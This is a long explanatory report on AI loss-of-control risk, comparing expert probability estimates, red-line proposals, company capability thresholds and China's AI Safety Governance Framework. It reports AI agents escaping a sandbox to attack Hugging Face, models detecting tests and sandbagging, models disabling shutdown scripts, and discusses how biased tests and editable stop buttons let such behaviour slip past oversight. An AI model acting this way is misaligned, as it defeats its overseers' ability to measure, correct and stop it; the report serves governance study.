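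Tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that models sometimes write during a test that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its result is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues' low grade for situational awareness offers only limited reassurance, because it depended more than their other grades on how they scored the studies. Stricter scoring would have lowered it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring would have raised it to "weakly plausible".

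Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can't approve every action. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that a person required to try will either approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They propose that people instead audit systems before and during use, monitor them for unusual behaviour, give them only the access they need, and make their actions reversible. Engineers already use such methods in other industries. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research.

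They also think the 2026 incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were caught misbehaving while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted strongly. If that pattern holds, society will get plenty of warning.

The pattern may be partly an illusion, since people know only about the incidents they have discovered. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning before the Hugging Face attack. The methods Kapoor and Narayanan recommend are the best available answer to the shortage of reviewers, but they won't work unless companies use them and act on the findings.

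### Whether people could undo the damage

Some AI failures will certainly be irreversible, because people can't bring back the dead or recall secrets that have spread. People disagree about whether a failure could become irreversible for humanity as a whole. Nobody has direct evidence that one could, and evidence from such a failure would come too late to be useful. Christiano himself describes the harms so far as very small.

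Christiano argues that a failure could grow faster than people could repair it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises his example, in which a much more capable model takes over the computers that run its tests, as OpenAI's agents did. The company might not be able to afford to undo the damage, and the model might then seize more to protect what it had. Christiano also worries about theft. If a company paused because its newest model was dangerous and someone then stole the weights, the company could no longer decide on its own whether the model ran.

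The blogger largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways this story could end better. The system might stop expanding its control once it has its reward, or because it assesses the risk as too great. People might also notice the problem while it is still practical to fix. Christiano's scenario therefore requires a system that keeps expanding its control after getting its reward, and no agent is known to have done that outside an experiment.

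Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to cause a catastrophe. The agent would need a means of causing mass harm, and people can defend against each means separately, for example by securing software and making biological weapons harder to produce. These defences also work against criminals, so they would be valuable even if no AI system ever went rogue. However, they only protect against dangers that people have anticipated.

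A loss of control might also have no single point of no return. The essay *engineering a safer world risk modelling and safety*, which applies ideas from safety engineering, describes it as an unfolding process that can become a vicious cycle. People would have many chances to intervene in such a process, but each change might seem too small to justify acting.

### Whether developers will stop first

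Christiano thinks developers are not on course to stop in time. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes his September statement that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level". Competition is one reason. Cohen believes safer training makes a system less capable. If so, a company that adopts it alone will fall behind, which is why Cohen calls for international coordination.

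Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem, and that regulation has ended many of them. Steamboat companies, mining companies and early airlines cut corners on safety until governments made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But in most of these industries, people learned from accidents that left society intact, so the comparison is reassuring only if people can also recover from the first serious AI accidents.

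### What the probabilities mean

Christiano's estimates are easy to confuse because they describe different events under different conditions. Infobae gives the September figures, thezvi quotes the podcast, and the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports the 20% estimate.

| Date (2026) | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None reported | 4% |
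| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None reported | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | Developers go as fast as they can | About 50% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About one in three |
| November | Loss of control within one year | Current course | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| November | Misalignment makes normal life impossible within one year | None reported | Perhaps 20% |

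Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk that humans will lose control of AI within a year roughly doubled in two months. He says he changed his view of how fast AI could advance because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science and a November report in which METR examined private data from Anthropic. He thinks the data, which outsiders can't check, fit a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress over the past six to 12 months. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* (2026) reports that he remains very unsure about timing and thinks AI could become able to fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years.

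Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on numbers like these. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and the laws of physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory.

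Their estimates therefore differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38%. Forecasters' past accuracy does little to show which estimate is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

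*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities at least lets people see who has been right about AI progress, whereas vague warnings can't be scored. And if an estimate of 10% can't be justified, treating the risk as negligible can't be justified either. Christiano accepts much of the criticism, since he says he has no quantitative model and no comparable events to go on.

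Breaking the argument into premises doesn't produce a reliable number either. If each of the five premises independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. But the premises are connected, because a more capable system is also harder to supervise and harder to recover from. If the premise about AI's abilities has a 50% chance, and each of the other four has a 90% chance when that one is true, the total is about 33%. Bates multiplied uncertain estimates in this way in an older essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, and got about 1.6%, a result that depends heavily on how the author treats such connections.

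Some expert surveys that appear to support Christiano are about dangers other than loss of control. TechTarget reports on an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack by criminals could cause that much damage without any AI system escaping control.

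A year without a disaster won't settle the dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #194*, warns readers not to treat forecasts about 2027 as promises, and expects some people to say the forecasters were discredited if the year passes quietly. But a quiet year is only about 1.1 times as likely if the chance of disaster that year is 0.1% as it is if the chance is 10%, so it would be weak evidence for the lower estimate. People could learn much more by measuring how long companies take to catch a misbehaving agent, and whether cheating becomes rarer as models improve.

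## Red lines and capability thresholds in company frameworks

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a loss of control is, so scientists and AI companies have written rules mostly about what an AI system can do. A red line forbids an ability or a behaviour outright. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

Suppose the coding agent described earlier becomes able to copy itself to another server. A red line against that ability would bar the company from building or releasing the agent, however good its safeguards. This leaves less room for argument, but the drafters have to be sure that no use of the ability is worth the danger. A capability threshold would let the company continue useful work once it had added safeguards, such as cutting the agent off from the internet and monitoring it, but someone would have to judge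 whether those safeguards were good enough.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all Turing Award winners, attended the Beijing meeting in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to an AI system that builds its successor.

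The statement's four other red lines concern AI systems that unduly increase their own power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or mislead designers and regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. Most of the lines concern what a system is able to do, so it could cross one without ever using the ability.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size. The Beijing statement doesn't specify what should happen to a system that crosses a line. Another statement by Chinese and Western scientists, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West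 Propose Joint Strategy*, calls for immediate termination of the system and all its copies, which would be hard if nobody knew where the copies were.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly opened its session. Its more than 200 initial signatories included ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

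The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, don't endorse any particular red line but offer examples. One would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers report holding six workshops in five countries within six months, and say the same six dangers, including loss of control, came up at each. It is much easier to agree on a list of dangers than on a rule, though, and their account of the campaign's progress includes no agreement between governments.

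### A spam filter that retrains itself

A hypothetical email company has a spam filter that retrains itself every night on messages users have marked as spam, tests the new version on a fixed sample, and replaces the old version if the new one does better. An engineer set this up two years ago, and nobody has looked at it since.

Read literally, the Beijing statement probably forbids this filter, which improves itself and produces a new AI system of similar or greater ability each night. The engineer's standing permission may count as explicit approval, but the statement also requires human assistance, and nobody assists with the nightly run. The company could argue that writing the schedule was the assistance. The Global Call's example is less restrictive because it requires only authorisation and covers only significant improvements. An increase from 98.0% to 98.1% in the share of spam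 caught would hardly qualify.

Suppose an AI company gives a research agent the same standing permission to retrain its own model, and the model gets 0.5% better each night on whatever scale the company uses. No single night's improvement is significant, but after a year the model is about six times as good. If one permission can cover any number of future versions, the red line allows the loop its drafters wanted to prevent. Requiring separate approval and assistance for every version would forbid the spam filter too.

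The important difference between the spam filter and the research agent is how much each permission covers. The filter can improve only at recognising spam, people wrote its training procedure and test, and the company can restore yesterday's version. The research agent can improve at research, including research on how to retrain itself. A workable rule might therefore allow standing permission for one named procedure for a fixed period, and end it early if the model improves by more than 10% since a person last approved it. The research agent would need a new approval on the twentieth night, while the filter might never reach the limit. This rule is a capability threshold because it sets a measured level at which people have to step in.

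The Beijing wording raises another problem, because open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests when researchers told them to. The researchers' instruction might count as approval, but the models have no built-in mechanism that requires approval. If the red line forbids the ability itself, developers have already crossed it with models that anyone can download.

### OpenAI's two levels

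OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) addresses the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is *High* if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is *Critical* if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

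OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

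Crossing these two thresholds has very different consequences. A model that reaches High in self-improvement requires only stronger security controls. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The Global Call cites the identical rule for cybersecurity as a red line that a company has already put into practice. It is at most a temporary red line, because OpenAI also writes the specification that ends the halt.

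*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed-up test would come too late. If research runs at five times its 2024 pace for seven months before anyone declares the threshold crossed, nearly three years' worth of progress will already have happened. At twice the 2024 pace, it would be 14 months' worth. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a model generation or say how many months "several" means. Its other objection is that the published report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked ability except self-improvement.

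The objection about lateness is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could declare the threshold crossed as soon as it had a superhuman research agent. But people may disagree for a long time about whether an agent is superhuman at research, and meanwhile the slower test would be the only clear one. The essay proposes halting when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This test would be clearer, but somebody would have to build a reliable set of two-month tasks, and finding out how long people need for them would take months.

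Self-replication gets less attention. Before 2025 OpenAI tracked it together with self-improvement, under model autonomy. OpenAI now treats it only as a subject for research, because it considered its accounts of how replication would lead to severe harm too immature. Loss of control isn't a tracked category either, but the cybersecurity rules address it. Once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI says such a model, if it could also act alone for long periods, might get around the sandboxes and monitors that the company relies on to track every other risk.

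The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around a sandbox, and nobody was monitoring them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework covered important agents that the company used only internally. But running an agent to test it isn't obviously a deployment, so a test of how dangerous the agents were could get less protection than ordinary use.

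### How the three companies compare

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set capability thresholds in advance and attach duties to them. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 edition, Anthropic's version 3.0 (effective February 2026), and DeepMind's September 2025 edition.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | High: a strong assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 pace | Two years of past progress in one year | Progress well above its historical rate, or AI that can replace a research team at similar cost |
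| Self-replication | A research subject, with no threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Loss of control | Safeguards against misalignment, required by other thresholds | Assessed as the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model | Levels for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |
| What crossing the research threshold requires | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until safeguards are specified | A published argument about the risk and how the company limits it | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
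| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Internal deployment | Covered for major new agents, and during development at Critical | Covered in the company's risk reports | Covered for large-scale use at the research thresholds |

Of the two old fears, self-replication and automated research, only automated research is a threshold at all three companies. The first edition of DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, included a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but later editions dropped it. The Global Call cites a 2024 DeepMind publication in which the median forecast for AI systems spreading across the internet by themselves was 2027. The companies can reasonably say that a copy is dangerous mainly because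 of what else it can do, such as breaking into servers, but even a fairly harmless model becomes harder to shut down once it has copies elsewhere.

The same model could also cross one company's research threshold but not another's. One that tripled the pace of progress would pass Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. The organisers of the Global Call want the companies to harmonise and strengthen their definitions of critical abilities, which would at least let outsiders compare the companies' decisions.

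### The first model over the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

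OpenAI slowed development but did not stop all work on Astra. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and kept many of Astra's workloads paused until they met new security standards. Some of Astra's training and testing that already met those standards continued. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

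OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws and which OpenAI also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

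The Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks would probably have forbidden both models, since a model with this ability could cause serious financial losses if someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI could answer that a model should be judged together with its safeguards, and that the Firefox fixes are a real benefit that a ban would have prevented. In practice, a threshold differs from a red line by allowing a company to release such a model if its safeguards are adequate. Whether OpenAI was right depends mostly on how well its safeguards hold, which is much harder for outsiders to check than whether a company has released a forbidden model.

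OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework, and on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, it was still working on a document to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear engineering. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each more capable model may behave in ways that the previous one did not.

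By 18 November, OpenAI required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These changes close much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. They also go well beyond the April 2025 framework, so that document alone gives an outdated picture of the company's practices.

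OpenAI has come closer to setting a red line on self-improvement. In September it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It added that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. The halt in the framework, however, ends once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, without requiring a public decision.

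### What ten test runs can show

A threshold also depends on how accurately developers can measure a model's ability. Suppose a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold if it succeeds at a dangerous task in at least five of ten runs. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, then:

*chance of exactly k successes = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10−k)*

where *C(10, k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten runs succeed. Adding up the chances for five to ten successes shows that a model with a true rate of 40% crosses the limit 37% of the time. Adding up those for zero to four shows that a model with a true rate of 60% stays below it 17% of the time.

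| Test | A 40% model crosses the limit | A 60% model stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 in 10 runs | 37% | 17% |
| Limit of 4 in 10 runs | 62% | 5% |
| Limit of 50 in 100 runs | 3% | 2% |

Lowering the limit catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the weaker models. Running the test more times reduces both errors, which is practical for a short computer task but perhaps not for a laboratory experiment that takes several weeks.

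Retesting can undo this protection. If the company ran the ten-run test up to three times and accepted the first result below the limit, the 60% model would pass 42% of the time instead of 17%. A framework should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require the company to report all of them. OpenAI's framework sets indicative scores in advance for its automated tests, but bases the final decision on a judgement of all the evidence.

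More runs don't help if the test is biased. A model might recognise the test and deliberately fail, which developers call sandbagging, or the testers might give it poor tools. If either problem lowers the 60% model's measured success rate to 45%, the model stays below the limit about 50% of the time in ten runs and about 82% of the time in 100. The larger test is therefore more likely to be wrong, and its result will look more convincing.

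OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Testers are supposed to use versions that rarely refuse, with the best available tools. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI showed the same caution in its August announcement about Astra. It tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, over three weeks before it confirmed the rating. For dangers this severe, tightening controls before the rating is confirmed is better than waiting, although some harmless models will face expensive restrictions.

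### Companies that can move their own limits

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the companies write them, decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules. The clearest test of this criticism is Anthropic, whose earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in all three company policies it compared.

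Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit, because if three companies are equally advanced and one stops for six months, the other two can still build the dangerous model just as soon.

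But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. A pledge to pause only with a comfortable lead also restricts a company least in a close race, when it is under the most pressure to compromise on safety. Anthropic may have been right that its old promise was unwise, but the change shows that outsiders can't rely on a company to keep a voluntary promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

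OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model it considered a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not stop it, because two companies could each justify a small reduction in safeguards by pointing to the other. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

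OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. This check depends on the board learning of a problem in time and being willing to overrule the chief executive.

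Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. OpenAI promised in August to revise its own after an attack exposed a gap in its monitoring, and refusing to change the rules would have been worse. Written pledges also do not predict conduct very well. OpenAI paused training and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although its framework gave it considerable freedom to proceed. But it decided for itself how long to pause and when the safeguards were good enough.

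Outside assessors could make such decisions easier to check. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and testing whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

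## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

A state standards committee publishes China's national framework, so no single AI company can rewrite it when a rule becomes inconvenient. However, companies help draft the framework and have no legal duty to follow it.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has more power over online services, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator. TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters of version 3.0 included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies.

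### A yardstick without the force of law

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 of the framework a governance "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. Version 3.0 isn't law either, but regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that ignores it may therefore have trouble with a regulator later, even if it has broken no law.

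Parts of the framework gain force when TC260 turns them into standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework to NIST's but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect within another nine months. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

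The pace has since increased. In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai two months later to discuss 16 proposed national standards.

A comprehensive AI law could make more of the framework binding, but China doesn't have one. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed drafts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against such a law, saying it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

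Regulators also need ways to check whether companies are following the framework. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre admitted that China still lacks routine expert testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. Until such testing is routine, regulators will have to rely heavily on what companies tell them.

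### Five principles and three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with five principles:

1. Be inclusive towards innovation, but prudent enough to ensure safety.
2. Base governance on risk, and adjust it quickly.
3. Combine technical measures with management.
4. Cooperate openly across countries and fields.
5. Ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control.

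Under the first principle, regulators should let companies test new products under supervision, with room for mistakes. But regulators should act promptly against dangers to the public, national security or human survival.

TC260 sorts the risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or maliciously. Version 3.0 has separate entries in this class for AI agents and for robots and other AI systems with bodies. Wen explains that an agent's actions online can now have consequences in the physical world. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts AI's escape from human control in this class.

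These classes separate some problems that belong together. A model that deceives its testers or refuses instructions is an inherent risk. An agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative to finish a legitimate task is an application risk, and the loss of human control that could follow is a derivative risk. A company that assigned each class to a different team might leave nobody responsible for the whole sequence.

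Each class of risk has its own countermeasures, and their quality varies. To keep AI from helping people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) asks developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training and to trace what customers use their systems for. A company can act on both requests. For the danger that nobody can explain a model's output, the framework asks developers to keep improving explainability, which only restates the problem as a goal.

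### Grading a repair scheduler

In version 2.0, TC260 introduced a system for grading risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria and sets out the grading principles in its first appendix.

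Suppose an electricity company wants an agent to schedule repairs on its power grid. The agent reads fault reports, orders parts, sends out crews and decides when to take each line out of service. If it disconnects two lines that back each other up, a hospital could lose power. The same idea might get very different grades depending on how the company carries it out:

| Version of the agent | Where it is used | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible grade |
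|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a schedule for an engineer to edit | Power supply | Only advises | One town | Moderate |
| Sends crews and disconnects lines itself | Power supply | Plans and acts alone | One province | Major |
| Does the same for the whole country | Power supply | Plans and acts alone | National | Extremely serious |

These grades are illustrative. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as fairly high-level, and its drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt it. An energy regulator, for instance, would have to decide how to combine the criteria. If it averaged them, an agent that could black out a town's only hospital might get a low grade because it served just one town. If it used only the most serious criterion, almost any software connected to the grid would count as a major risk, and the grades would no longer help the regulator set priorities.

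The criteria also suit finished products better than models still under development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and their test was not supposed to affect anything outside OpenAI, so they might have scored high only on intelligence. AI companies' capability thresholds suit such a case better because they apply no matter how few people use a model.

### How the loss-of-control passage changed

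Version 1.0 lists loss of control as its last risk, under ethics. TC260 describes a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans".

A year later, TC260 expanded the scenario in version 2.0, adding that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Such a leap might not give regulators time to write standards, as a gradual danger would. Version 2.0 also introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that this principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

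By version 3.0, the framework describes part of the danger as current rather than future. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. If TC260 means that this self-improvement already sustains itself, its claim goes further than the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues supports.

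Version 3.0 also has a box on reported model behaviors. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. This last description fits the attack on Hugging Face, although TC260 doesn't name a company. In August 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using for tests, according to The Straits Times.

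China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said in 2023 that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure this.

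The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled these statements to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, so the selection is one-sided. But Xi's list reappears almost word for word in the fifth principle of version 3.0, published two months later. Officials who apply the framework will know that the wording comes from Xi.

### Circuit breakers and the final human decision

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 offers two main remedies for loss of control. People should make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation, and they should be able to use "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it.

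Version 3.0 adds a risk management framework for agents in its second appendix. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the framework to the way a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve its high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running.

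These rules would be useful for the repair scheduler. The company could let the agent read fault reports and edit the repair calendar but require approval before it disconnects a line. Suppose the agent makes 600 schedule changes a day, 30 of which would disconnect a line. An engineer who had to approve all 600 in an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds for each and would probably approve nearly all of them. If only the 30 dangerous changes needed approval, the engineer would have 16 minutes for each.

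The rule then depends on recognising which actions are dangerous. If the company's software mislabelled 1% of the disconnections as routine, about one every three days would go ahead without approval.

These measures are well suited to everyday failures, such as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but less suited to the dangers TC260 describes. One-click control fails if the agent can edit the script behind the button, as some of the models in TC260's box did. The company would have to put the switch out of the agent's reach, for example by having someone cut the power to the agent's servers. Even that would stop only the copies on those servers. Giving each agent an identity would help the company spot an unregistered agent on its own network, but not one running on someone else's hardware.

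A circuit breaker also needs a limit chosen in advance, and a system that suddenly became much more intelligent might do harm without crossing it. Requiring a human to make the final decision at critical stages could be a strong safeguard against recursive self-improvement if training a new model counted as one of those stages. A person would then have to approve each successor, as in the IDAIS scientists' Beijing statement. But approval would offer little protection if nobody could understand what the successor could do.

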